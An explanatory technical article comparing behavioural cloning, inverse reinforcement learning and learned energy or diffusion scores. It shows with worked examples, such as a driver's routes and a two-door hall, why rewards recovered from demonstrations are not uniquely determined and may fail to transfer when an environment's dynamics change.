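# Objectives learned from demonstrations and rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning: how they differ, and whether optimising them gives the intended behaviour

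## Learning from demonstrations: the two kinds of learned function

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour from recorded examples of it. The recordings are called demonstrations, and the person or program that produced them is called the expert. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. For example, few people who can drive across a city could write a formula that ranks the possible routes.

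*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, separates methods that reproduce how the expert acts from methods that infer why. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's choice in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to explain those choices by finding a reward function, a rule for scoring each step, under which the expert's behaviour earns the highest total or close to it. Many working systems do something in between, learning a numerical score from the demonstrations and then searching for the action that scores best. This score may be a different kind of thing from a reward, even though it also favours what the expert did and a machine optimises it. Optimising it may produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

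### A driver's routes

Suppose a car has recorded every trip its driver made across a city in a year. In this example, the *state* is the intersection the car is at and the driver's destination. An *action* is the choice of a road out of that intersection. The *dynamics* describe how a state and an action lead to the next state. They are close to deterministic on a street map, because each road leads to a particular intersection, though closures and diversions add some chance. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 90% chance of turning right at a particular corner when the destination is the airport.

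A *reward function* r(s, a) scores a single step, where s is the state and a the action. For this driver it might be minus the minutes the road takes, with a further deduction for a toll. The *return* of a trip is the sum of its rewards. (Textbooks often shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step; for a trip with a definite end a plain sum will do.) The *value* V(s) of a state is the return the driver can expect from there onward under a given policy, and the *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards:

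Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the expected value of the next state.

The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the *advantage* of the action, the amount by which its expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

The reward r for a road depends only on that road, while its Q-value also accounts for everything that comes after it. A slow, ugly street can therefore have a low reward but a high Q-value if it leads to the motorway. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, unlike a reward function, a Q-function contains the dynamics of the environment.

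### Behavioural cloning and compounding errors

Behavioural cloning trains a policy π to predict the driver's action from the state. Each recorded moment supplies a pair, the state and the action the driver took in it, and the learner adjusts π to make the recorded actions probable, usually by minimising the sum of −log π(a | s) over all the pairs. The method needs no reward function, map or practice drives. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), policies learned from fixed sets of human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison failed to solve.

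Its weakness is that during training the learner sees only states the expert visited, while in use its own choices determine which states come next. If the car takes a wrong turn onto a street with no recordings, the policy has little data to guide it, and a poor choice there takes the car further from the recorded streets. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe this as a case of covariate shift, the general term for a difference between a model's training data and the data it encounters in use.

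Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, over a trip of T steps that each carry a penalty between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound, under which the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because each of the T steps has a chance of about ε of being the first mistake, and in the worst case the first mistake spoils all the steps that follow, of which there may be nearly T. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated mistakes would add 0.1 to the penalty per trip on average, while the bound allows 10. In some problems the penalty does grow with T².

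Ross and his co-authors also proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The learner drives, the expert names the right action for each state the learner reached, the new pairs are added to the training data, and the cycle repeats. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. In a grid of city blocks u is a couple of minutes, but on a motorway with distant exits it is much larger, which weakens the guarantee. DAgger also needs an expert who will name the right action in situations that a competent driver would not have got into.

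*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic growth is partly an artefact of the training loss. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the learner minimises the log loss given above, one policy serves for all time steps, and the set of candidate policies includes the expert's. Then the shortfall in return is of order R·log|Π|/n, where R is the range of possible returns, |Π| the number of candidate policies and n the number of recorded trips. The length of the trip affects this bound only through R, so the growth is linear at worst. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the cloned policy worse once returns were put on a common scale.

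Setting a steering angle, unlike choosing among three roads, is a continuous decision. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a much harsher result for such decisions. In some problems, a smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves and the expert is also smooth and deterministic. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other, and too few recordings for the learner to tell which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but the learner would then not be imitating the expert. The paper also identifies ways around the result: policies that commit to several actions at a time, policies with richer randomness, and demonstrations that spread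 widely enough over the possible states.

In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a tabletop game, the learner moves a peg to play a ball. A policy cloned from 80,000 time steps of human play learned to track the ball, but its peg ended up against the walls, where the human players' pegs did not go. The experimenters also varied the synthetic demonstrations from 80,000 to 5 million steps. Prediction on unseen expert states improved with each increase (the share of variance explained rose from 0.44 to 0.67), but the gap to the expert in play stayed flat. A good fit to an expert's choices is therefore weak evidence about what the fitted function will do in states the expert never reached, and this applies to learned scores as much as to policies.

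### The case for learning a reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the alternative in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Their motive was the view, which they said reinforcement learning presupposes, that the reward function and not the policy is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

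*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) counts the numbers that each approach has to learn in the driver example. With |S| intersections and |A| roads out of each, a cloned policy for one destination takes |S||A| numbers, and policies for all destinations take |S|²|A|. A reward for each road takes |S||A| numbers in total, and a route planner can then handle any destination. For 10,000 intersections with three exits each, the policies take 300 million numbers and the reward takes 30,000. The comparison assumes a lookup table. A neural network that receives the destination as an input would narrow the gap, so succinctness is probably the weaker half of the argument.

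The stronger argument for learning a reward function is that it can transfer to new situations. Gammelli and his co-authors give nearly the same example. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. A reward function may instead capture a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which a planner can apply on streets that no recording covers. Drivers' preferences have been a test bed for IRL since Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), modelled the choices of 25 taxi drivers over more than 100,000 miles. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide, on a problem with hundreds of millions of states.

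A third advantage, according to Swamy and colleagues, is that IRL resists compounding errors, because the learner acts in the environment during training and experiences the consequences of its mistakes. This advantage seems to come more from the interaction than from the reward, since the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to every method that learns from expert data alone, including IRL without further interaction with the environment.

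Ng and Russell's sentence is also about the reward function that defines a task. A reward function *recovered from demonstrations* may be less robust and transferable, because many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. IRL methods choose among them with extra assumptions, such as the maximum-entropy model of how the expert picks actions.

### Scores that a system optimises when it runs

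A cloned policy maps a state directly to an action. The in-between systems instead learn a scalar function from the demonstrations, which assigns a number to a state-action pair or an entire planned route. When the system runs, a search procedure or planner generates candidates, and the system carries out the one with the best number. A *learned objective* is any scalar function that a system learns from demonstrations and then optimises to choose behaviour, whether or not it is a reward. *Test-time optimisation* is the search the system performs when it is in use.

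IRL rewards often end up in this role too. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, describe a common recipe in robotics: first recover a reward by IRL, then hand it to model predictive control, a procedure that finds the best short plan, executes its first step and plans again. Learned objectives fall into four families:

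- Energies and log-probabilities, which measure how typical of the expert an action or trajectory is.
- Discriminators, the outputs of a classifier that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's.
- Costs trained through a planner, which the training procedure adjusts until a particular planner returns the expert's route.
- IRL rewards, per-step scores under which the expert's behaviour has the highest return or nearly so.

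All four can agree on the recorded trips. At a corner where the driver nearly always turned right, the right turn has a high log-probability, and it may also lead onto a road with a high reward. Suppose the city closes a bridge further along that route. The turn's log-probability stays the same because it describes the driver's past choices. The reward for each open road is also unchanged, but a planner that adds up rewards over the whole trip will now find a detour.

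### Three questions and two tests

It is easy to run together three questions about a learned objective:

1. Is it the same kind of object as an IRL reward, that is, a score for single steps that a planner can add up over time and that does not have the dynamics of one environment built into it?
2. Does optimising it reproduce the behaviour in the demonstrations?
3. Does optimising it produce the intended behaviour, meaning what the people who supplied the demonstrations want done?

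A learned objective can reproduce the demonstrated behaviour without producing the intended behaviour. For example, a taxi firm might record drivers who habitually speed, but want a system that drives quickly and legally. An objective that perfectly reproduced their driving would make the system speed too, whether or not that objective was a true reward.

The *retraining test* is the natural way to check whether a learned function reproduces the expert's behaviour. The experimenter freezes the function, discards any policy trained alongside it, and trains a new policy on it from scratch in the original environment. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) applied this test to rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, but their reason for using it also applies to demonstrations. A policy trained alongside a reward function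 may behave well even though a new policy trained on the frozen function would not. In that case, they argue, the method has at most learned a policy, and the "reward" was only a training aid.

A retraining test can fail because behaviour unlike the expert's scores higher under the learned function, or because the expert's behaviour scores highest but the optimiser doesn't find it. Sapora and colleagues therefore treat effective retraining and efficient retraining as separate problems. If the experimenter knows the true reward, running the same optimiser on it helps to tell the two causes apart.

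A pass also leaves open whether the learned function depends on the original environment's dynamics. If the function equals the advantage of the expert's actions, and the expert is optimal, choosing the highest-scoring action at each step immediately reproduces the expert's behaviour, even though the function has those dynamics built into it. The *transfer test* is meant to detect this dependence. It repeats the procedure after a change in the dynamics, such as the closed bridge, and compares the result with what the expert would do under the new conditions. In simulation, the experimenter can compute what the expert would do from the true reward, but with human experts someone has to collect new demonstrations. A failure does not always mean that the function contains the old dynamics, because the change may also lead into states where the demonstrations never constrained the function's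 values.

Both tests use the expert as the standard, so neither can show whether the behaviour was intended. Checking that requires a standard from outside the recordings. In a simulation, this can be a reward the experimenter wrote down beforehand. In the taxi firm's case, somebody has to look at the routes and judge whether they are what the firm wanted.

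## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers

To infer a reward from behaviour, an analyst needs a rule for how rewards produce behaviour. Most of the literature uses one of two rules: the expert always takes a best action, or the expert takes better actions more often, with probabilities given by a fixed formula. Under either rule, more than one reward fits the same behaviour. This matters little while the environment stays the same, but once it changes, optimising different rewards that fit can lead to completely different behaviour.

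### Experts who are exactly optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the case in which only the reward is unknown. The environment has finitely many states, the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and the expert takes one fixed action in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ < 1. Let P₁ be the matrix whose rows give the probabilities of each next state after the expert's action, and P_a the same matrix for some other action a. The expert's values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

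The expert is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average. The reward for the current state plays no part in the comparison, because it is the same whatever the expert does next. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, uses this step to reduce optimality to the condition P₁V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives, for every action a and in every state,

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

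These are linear inequalities in R, and IRL in its original sense means finding an R that satisfies them. There is always more than one, since doubling a solution gives another, and a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Rawat and Rust (2026) recount the main objection in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey comparing IRL with its counterpart in economics. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so it is odd to require that they beat every alternative by a wide margin.

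An exactly optimal expert would also vary its choices only between equally good actions. If a driver turns right on 88% of trips and left on the rest, the only rewards that fit make the two turns equally good, which doesn't explain why the driver turns right more often.

### The maximum-entropy model

The maximum-entropy model supposes that the expert maximises the expected sum of rewards plus a bonus for randomness. At each step the bonus is α times the entropy of the expert's choice, −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The constant α is called the temperature. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the formulas for the best policy under this objective:

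- Soft Q-function: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]
- Soft value: V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)
- Policy: π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

Here s′ is the next state and E averages over the places where action a may lead. The soft value works like a maximum with its corner rounded off. It lies just above the largest Q-value when one action dominates, and further above when several are close. Every action gets some probability, and better actions get more. As α shrinks towards zero the policy approaches exact optimality, and as α grows it approaches an even spread. Taking logarithms in the policy formula gives

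α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

and the right-hand side is the soft advantage of the action.

Economists arrived at the same formulas without assuming that anyone values randomness. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person always takes the best action, but part of the reward is visible only to that person. For example, a driver may know that she wants to pass the bakery today. Rawat and Rust show that if these hidden parts follow a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, the choices look random to an outsider, with exactly the probabilities above.

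For example, an expert stands in a hall, A, with two doors. Action b leads to room B and action c to room C. Leaving B gives a reward of 2, leaving C gives 0, and either exit ends the trip. Choosing a door gives no reward, and the temperature and discount factor are both 1. Each room has only one way out, so V(B) = 2 and V(C) = 0. In the hall, Q(A, b) = 2 and Q(A, c) = 0, so V(A) = ln(e² + 1) = 2.127. The expert picks b with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88.1% of the time.

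A maximum-entropy IRL algorithm runs this calculation in reverse. In Ziebart and co-authors' 2010 version, the analyst writes the reward as a weighted sum of known features. The algorithm computes soft values for the current weights, working backwards from the end of the trip. It then works forwards to compute how often the resulting policy would meet each feature, and raises the weight of any feature that the expert meets more often. Suppose the only feature is "leaves room B". At weight 0 the policy passes through B on half of its trips and the expert does so on 88.1%, so the algorithm raises the weight to 2, where the frequencies match. If the analyst had chosen the feature "takes door b" instead, the algorithm would have stopped at the same weight with the same perfect fit.

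### The rewards that fit one environment

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom remains. Suppose the demonstrations are so plentiful that the analyst knows π exactly, and also knows the dynamics, γ and α. A reward r then explains π if and only if, for some function V of the state,

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Any function V will do, and each one gives exactly one reward.

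Half of the proof takes one line. If π is the best policy for r, then α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s, a) with r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and rearranging gives the formula.

For the converse, pick any V, define r by the formula, and check that V really is the soft value of that reward. Adding γE[V(s′)] to r(s, a) leaves α log π(a | s) + V(s). Using this as the Q-function in the soft-value formula gives

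α log Σₐ exp((α log π(a | s) + V(s))/α) = V(s) + α log Σₐ π(a | s) = V(s),

because the probabilities sum to 1. So V satisfies the equation that defines the soft value, and for γ < 1 that equation has only one solution. The policy formula then returns π itself. When trips have a definite end, as in the hall, γ can equal 1, because the value at the end is fixed and the others follow by working backwards.

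The freedom amounts to one number per state, as Rolland, Viano and colleagues also report in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). On the street map with 10,000 intersections, the policy for one destination determines only 20,000 of the reward's 30,000 numbers and leaves 10,000 free, because the three probabilities at each intersection must sum to 1.

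The unit of reward is also a convention, because only the ratio of reward to temperature affects the policy. A reward of 4 at temperature 2 would produce the same 88.1%. Most of this literature treats the temperature α as known, which amounts to measuring rewards in units of α.

Setting V to zero everywhere gives r = α log π. Rawat and Rust call this the "trivial estimator", since it fits the expert's behaviour perfectly no matter what the expert wanted. This is also why a learned log-probability or energy can be mistaken for a reward. In the hall, it assigns a reward to each door and none to the rooms. The table compares this log-probability reward with the true one, here called the room reward, and with a mixture that also fits. The last column gives the choices after somebody swaps the doors, so that b leads to C and c leads to B.

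| Reward | Taking b | Taking c | Leaving B | Leaving C | Picks b, original doors | Picks b, doors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room reward | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Log-probability reward | −0.127 | −2.127 | 0 | 0 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Mixture | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 88.1% | 50% |

All three rewards pass the retraining test in the original hall. After the swap, the expert goes to room B, where the money now is, and collects 1.76 per trip on average. An agent that optimises the log-probability reward keeps using door b and collects 0.24.

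Let d be the reward for taking b minus the reward for taking c, and let w be the reward for leaving B minus the reward for leaving C. The demonstrations establish that d + w = 2, but the choice after the swap depends on d − w, which can be any number. Even unlimited demonstrations in the original hall are therefore compatible with any probability of choosing b after the swap strictly between 0 and 1.

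### Shaping, and why it differs from a frozen log-probability

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied a closely related question, namely which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. They showed that potential-based shaping does, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. In the discounted sum over a trajectory, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final potential is zero, every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. They also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, can make a bad policy look best in some environment.

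The log-probability reward resembles shaping with Φ = V, since α log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), but it averages V(s′) over the dynamics at the time of the demonstrations, whereas shaping uses the value of the state actually reached. This is why the log-probability reward fails after the door swap, while shaping is harmless in every environment. In the hall, shaping would give V(B) − V(A) = −0.127 for entering room B and V(C) − V(A) = −2.127 for entering room C, through either door. After the swap, an agent with the shaped reward would pick c 88.1% of the time, as the expert does. The log-probability reward would still assign −0.127 to door b, because it incorporates the old dynamics, in which b led to B.

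Letting the reward depend on the next state introduces another ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under the maximum-entropy model, perfect knowledge of the policy determines a reward of the form r(s, a, s′) only up to two kinds of change. One is shaping, and the other is any redistribution of reward among the possible next states that keeps the average for each action the same.

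Suppose door b leads to B nine times in ten and to C otherwise. Adding −1.25 to the reward when b leads to B and +11.25 when it leads to C changes the average reward by zero, so it does not affect the expert's behaviour. If the odds later reverse, the same additions average +10, and other additions that average zero under the original odds could give any number instead of 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, wherever the dynamics have changed, the original demonstrations do not limit the average reward that a fitted r(s, a, s′) may give. This does not hold for rewards of the form r(s, a), which have only the freedom in V.

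More rewards fit the data when the data are less informative. Recorded trips carry no information about places that no trip can reach, and an exactly optimal expert's behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. This ambiguity is a problem when transferring the reward to a different environment, but not when finding the best policy for the original one, because all the rewards that fit share that policy.

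### Assuming more about the reward

One way to narrow the set is to assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. In the hall, taking b and taking c must then give the same reward, so d = 0 and w = 2. This excludes the log-probability reward and gives the right prediction for the swap. Adversarial IRL relies on this assumption for its guarantee of transferable rewards.

Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which the assumption determines the reward up to a constant. With deterministic dynamics, two states are linked if some state leads to both of them in one step, and the condition is that chains of these links connect all the states. The hall example fails this condition because A leads to both B and C, which links them to each other, but nothing links A to either. Adding the same reward to both rooms would therefore not change the demonstrations. This does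 not affect the swap, but it would matter if a third door were added that led from the hall straight outside, with a reward of 0. If the rooms' rewards are 2 and 0, the expert would use the new door on 11% of trips. If they are 0 and −2, which fits the demonstrations equally well, the expert would use it on 47%.

The state-only assumption may also be false. Some policies have no state-only reward that explains them, so we can sometimes detect the mistake from the data, but not in the hall. An expert who likes door b and doesn't care about the rooms also picks it 88.1% of the time. The state-only assumption wrongly assigns the reward of 2 to room B, so it predicts the wrong door after the swap. Rawat and Rust think that economic applications rarely satisfy the assumption, because what people gain or pay there usually depends on what they do. For instance, a driver's toll depends on which road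 they choose, and that choice is an action. Treating each road as a separate state solves this on a street map, but not where the recordings omit the extra states.

Economists more often assume an *anchor action*, one action in each state whose reward the analyst already knows. For readers of a serialised novel, a natural anchor is to stop reading, with a reward of zero. This supplies one number per state, which is exactly how much information is missing. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor still gives a perfect fit. In the hall, an analyst who sets the rewards for taking c, leaving B and leaving C to zero will assign the whole reward of 2 to door b, and will expect the expert to keep using that door after the swap.

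### Watching the expert in a second environment

More evidence can replace some of these assumptions. The analyst can measure d − w by watching the same expert again after the swap. If the expert now picks c 88.1% of the time, then d − w = −2, which combined with d + w = 2 gives d = 0 and w = 2. If the expert still picks b 88.1% of the time, then d = 2 and w = 0. Observing the expert under a different discount factor can also distinguish these cases. With γ = ½, an expert who cares about the rooms would pick b 73% of the time, while one who likes the door itself would still pick it 88.1% of the time.

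Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two environments with the same states, actions and reward, but with different dynamics or discount factors. Let E and γ belong to one environment and Ẽ and γ̃ to the other. Their condition is that

u(s) − γE[u(s′)] = ũ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ũ(s′)] for all s and a

holds only when u or ũ is constant. Each side is a change to the reward that would go unnoticed in one of the environments, so the condition rules out any change, other than adding a constant, that would go unnoticed in both. Under it, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant, or else show that no single reward explains both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the failure in terms of shaping: identification is impossible if one potential in the first environment and a different one in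 the second lead to the same shaped reward.

The condition involves |S||A| equations in only 2|S| unknowns, so it is usually met when there are several actions with varied effects. The two halls do not meet it, because an equal extra payment in both rooms still cannot be detected. They are still enough to predict what the expert would do under any arrangement of the two doors. Transfer does not generally require full identification. According to Rawat and Rust, Rolland and co-authors proved that sufficiently independent dynamics can guarantee transfer even when part of the reward remains undetermined.

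In practice, the two environments should differ substantially. If they are nearly alike, the theorem still applies, but small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the recovered reward.

A deadline can substitute for a second environment in identifying the reward. An expert who must finish by a known time acts differently with two steps left than with ten, even if the reward for each step never changes. Cao and colleagues show when this variation is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, given the final reward. In a deterministic environment, for example, it is enough that the expert can wait in the starting state and can reach every other state from it with at least one step to spare.

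### Choosing which environments to use

Demonstrations take up an expert's time, so an engineer who can vary the environment has to choose which variations the expert should demonstrate the task in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose. In each round, the learner picks from a fixed list of environments with different dynamics, such as robot workspaces whose objects differ in mass or friction, and the expert demonstrates the task in the one it picked.

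The method first cycles through the list until it has a usable estimate of the reward. It then picks the dynamics in which demonstrations would add the most information about the reward. To measure this, it calculates how strongly the best policy in those dynamics would change in response to the changes in reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. A change that amounts to shaping doesn't alter the best policy, however many demonstrations the learner collects.

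Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial cycling, the worst shortfall in return across the listed dynamics falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on the length of the list. Dynamics outside the list have a further error that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the listed dynamics reveal. The proof assumes a finite environment, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model at a known temperature. If the assumed temperature is wrong, the error grows in proportion to the resulting misfit.

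Their experiments used random environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations drawn from a list of ten dynamics, they tested each method on 1,000 unseen dynamics. When the listed dynamics differed unevenly, the worst shortfall was 0.126 for active selection without the initial cycling and 0.196 for cycling throughout. It was 0.244 for IRL from a single environment and 0.200 for behavioural cloning from a single environment. Cloning also beat single-environment IRL when the dynamics were evenly diverse (0.151 against 0.182). These are small artificial problems, and simple indicators of states and actions do little to help the learner choose among the candidate rewards. Still, the result is evidence against the general claim that a reward recovered in one environment transfers better than a copied policy.

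In a second experiment, with 100 random mazes, active selection without the initial cycling did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling did after 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When an expert wanders evenly around such a maze, it shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward.

### Carrying a reward from one environment to another

Often the demonstrations come from one environment and the system has to work in another. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using recorded transitions from both environments. They first remove the ambiguity in the reward by assuming a generalised anchor, which means that the analyst specifies the average reward in each state under some chosen policy.

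Hao and colleagues show that estimating the reward in the source environment, then planning with it in the target environment as if it were exact, passes errors in the estimate directly into the plan. They propose solving the equations for both environments together, which cancels the direct effect of small errors in the source equations. The two procedures give the same answer with unlimited data, so solving jointly improves accuracy only when data are limited. Experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the analysis. The paper also bounds the shortfall of the resulting policy, provided the recorded data cover the states and actions that matter in the target environment.

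The bound applies to the reward that the anchor selects. If the expert's actual reward violates the anchor assumption, both procedures converge on the best policy for a different reward, and more data will not correct the error.

Demonstrations also need broad coverage, because a change in the dynamics can send an agent to states the expert seldom visited. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) ease this requirement by pooling demonstrations from many agents that have different rewards but act in the same environment. They assume the rewards are low-rank, roughly meaning that a few shared components make up all the agents' rewards, so an agent need not visit every state as long as others do. They give finite-sample guarantees for both the recovered rewards and the policies learned in new environments, and the computation needed for planning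 grows with the number of components rather than the number of agents. However, pooling alone does not remove the ambiguity, because all the agents face the same dynamics. Adding a shaping term to each shared component can still leave every agent's behaviour unchanged.

### Predictions that all the candidates share

IRL therefore recovers a set of candidate rewards, and an algorithm's assumptions determine which one it returns. Whether that choice matters depends on the question. Rawat and Rust point to work in economics showing that some predictions about changed conditions are the same for every reward in the set.

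Suppose the reward for leaving room B rises by 1 and the doors stay as they were. Every candidate predicts that the expert will pick b 95.3% of the time, because the increase adds 1 to Q(A, b) whatever the other rewards are. The candidates also make the same predictions as each other whenever the dynamics stay fixed and the reward changes by a known amount. A city could use any of them to predict how drivers would respond to a new toll, provided it can express the toll in the reward's units.

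Closing a bridge is nearly as safe, provided the closure only removes an option and every other road leads where it did before. The candidate rewards then still differ only by shaping, so a planner that adds up the reward over the whole trip will find the same detour with each. A transfer test that only closes roads therefore cannot tell the candidates apart. The candidates lead to different routes when a junction is rebuilt so that a familiar exit leads somewhere else, which is the same kind of change as the door swap.

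## Energies and log-probabilities: scores that already contain the future

Many systems that optimise a learned score at run time do not try to recover a reward. They learn how typical each action is of the expert and take the most typical one. In the two-door hall, such a score favours door b because a reward of 2 lies behind it, although walking through the door itself earns nothing. A planner that adds up these scores over a trip, as it would rewards, can count the same 2 more than once.

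### Fitting an energy to the expert's actions

An energy E(s, a) is a number that a trained network assigns to each state-action pair. It is low for actions the expert is likely to take. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) uses such a network as a policy. In each state, the robot searches for the action with the lowest energy and carries it out. The policy is "implicit" because no network outputs the action directly.

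Energies help when several actions are acceptable. A driver can pass a parked lorry on the left or the right, but a network that predicts a single steering angle will tend towards the average of the two and hit the lorry. An energy can have a separate minimum for each route. *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities* (2025) gives this as a reason for using energies in simulated driving.

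An energy defines a probability for each action through the Gibbs formula

π(a | s) = exp(−E(s, a))/Z(s),

where Z(s) is the total of exp(−E(s, a)) over all actions, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. For continuous actions this total is an integral that is usually too hard to compute. *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) sets out the InfoNCE loss that takes its place. For each recorded action a, the training program draws M alternatives ã₁, …, ã_M from the permitted range and minimises

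−log [exp(−E(s, a)) / (exp(−E(s, a)) + Σₘ exp(−E(s, ãₘ)))].

The loss is small when the recorded action has a much lower energy than the alternatives. If the alternatives are spread evenly over the range and data are plentiful, the energy that minimises the loss is −log π(a | s) plus a number that can differ from state to state. The loss does not determine that number, because adding 5 to every energy in one state multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e⁻⁵, which cancels.

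Diffusion policies, which are now common in robotics, learn the slope of the log-probability instead of its height. They are trained by denoising score matching, in which the training program adds random noise of a known size σ to a recorded action and the network learns to predict the noise. Minus the predicted noise, divided by σ, estimates the *score*, ∇ₐ log π(a | s), which is the direction of change in the action that raises its probability fastest. To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise and moves along the estimated slope in many small steps. The network learns the slope for a blurred version of the expert's choices, and the blur disappears only as σ approaches zero. Because the slope is taken with respect to the action, it also carries no information about terms that depend only on the state, so it can't determine the unknown number for each state.

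### What the energy measures

Under the maximum-entropy model, α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). An energy that fits the expert perfectly is therefore

E(s, a) = −Q(s, a)/α + c(s),

where c(s) is an arbitrary offset for each state. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, prove this for score matching. V(s) does not depend on the action, so it vanishes when they take the slope of the log-probability, leaving ∇ₐQ equal to α times the score. Integrating over actions gives back Q, except for one constant per state.

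The theorem's name, "score-reward equivalence", is a little misleading, because the function it recovers is the soft Q-function, not the reward. The two coincide only when nothing that follows depends on the action. A remark in the same paper more exactly describes the result as the soft advantage, or the soft Q-function up to terms that depend on the state.

The energy therefore ranks the actions within a state correctly, but the difference between energies in two states includes the unknown c(s) − c(s′). In the hall, training makes door b's energy 2 lower than door c's. It doesn't constrain the energies in the rooms, because each room has only one exit, which has probability 1 whatever its energy.

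Ji and colleagues show that if the learned slope is wrong by at most η everywhere, the energy difference between two actions in the same state is wrong by at most η times the distance between the actions. No such bound is possible for actions in different states.

EnergyFlow is a diffusion policy whose network outputs a single energy, which the program differentiates to get the slope. This prevents the slopes from forming a cycle in which each of three actions appears better than the one before it. Such cycles can occur in an ordinary diffusion network, because it outputs the slope directly and its outputs need not be the slopes of any surface.

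### Picking the best action in each state

Choosing the action with the lowest energy is the same as choosing the one with the highest Q. The offsets don't matter because the comparison is within one state, and planning ahead is unnecessary because Q already includes the consequences. In the hall, an agent following this rule takes door b on every trip and collects 2, while the expert, who sometimes takes c, collects 1.76 on average. (The difference between taking the most likely option and sampling also matters for language models.) If somebody swaps the doors, the agent still takes b every time and collects nothing.

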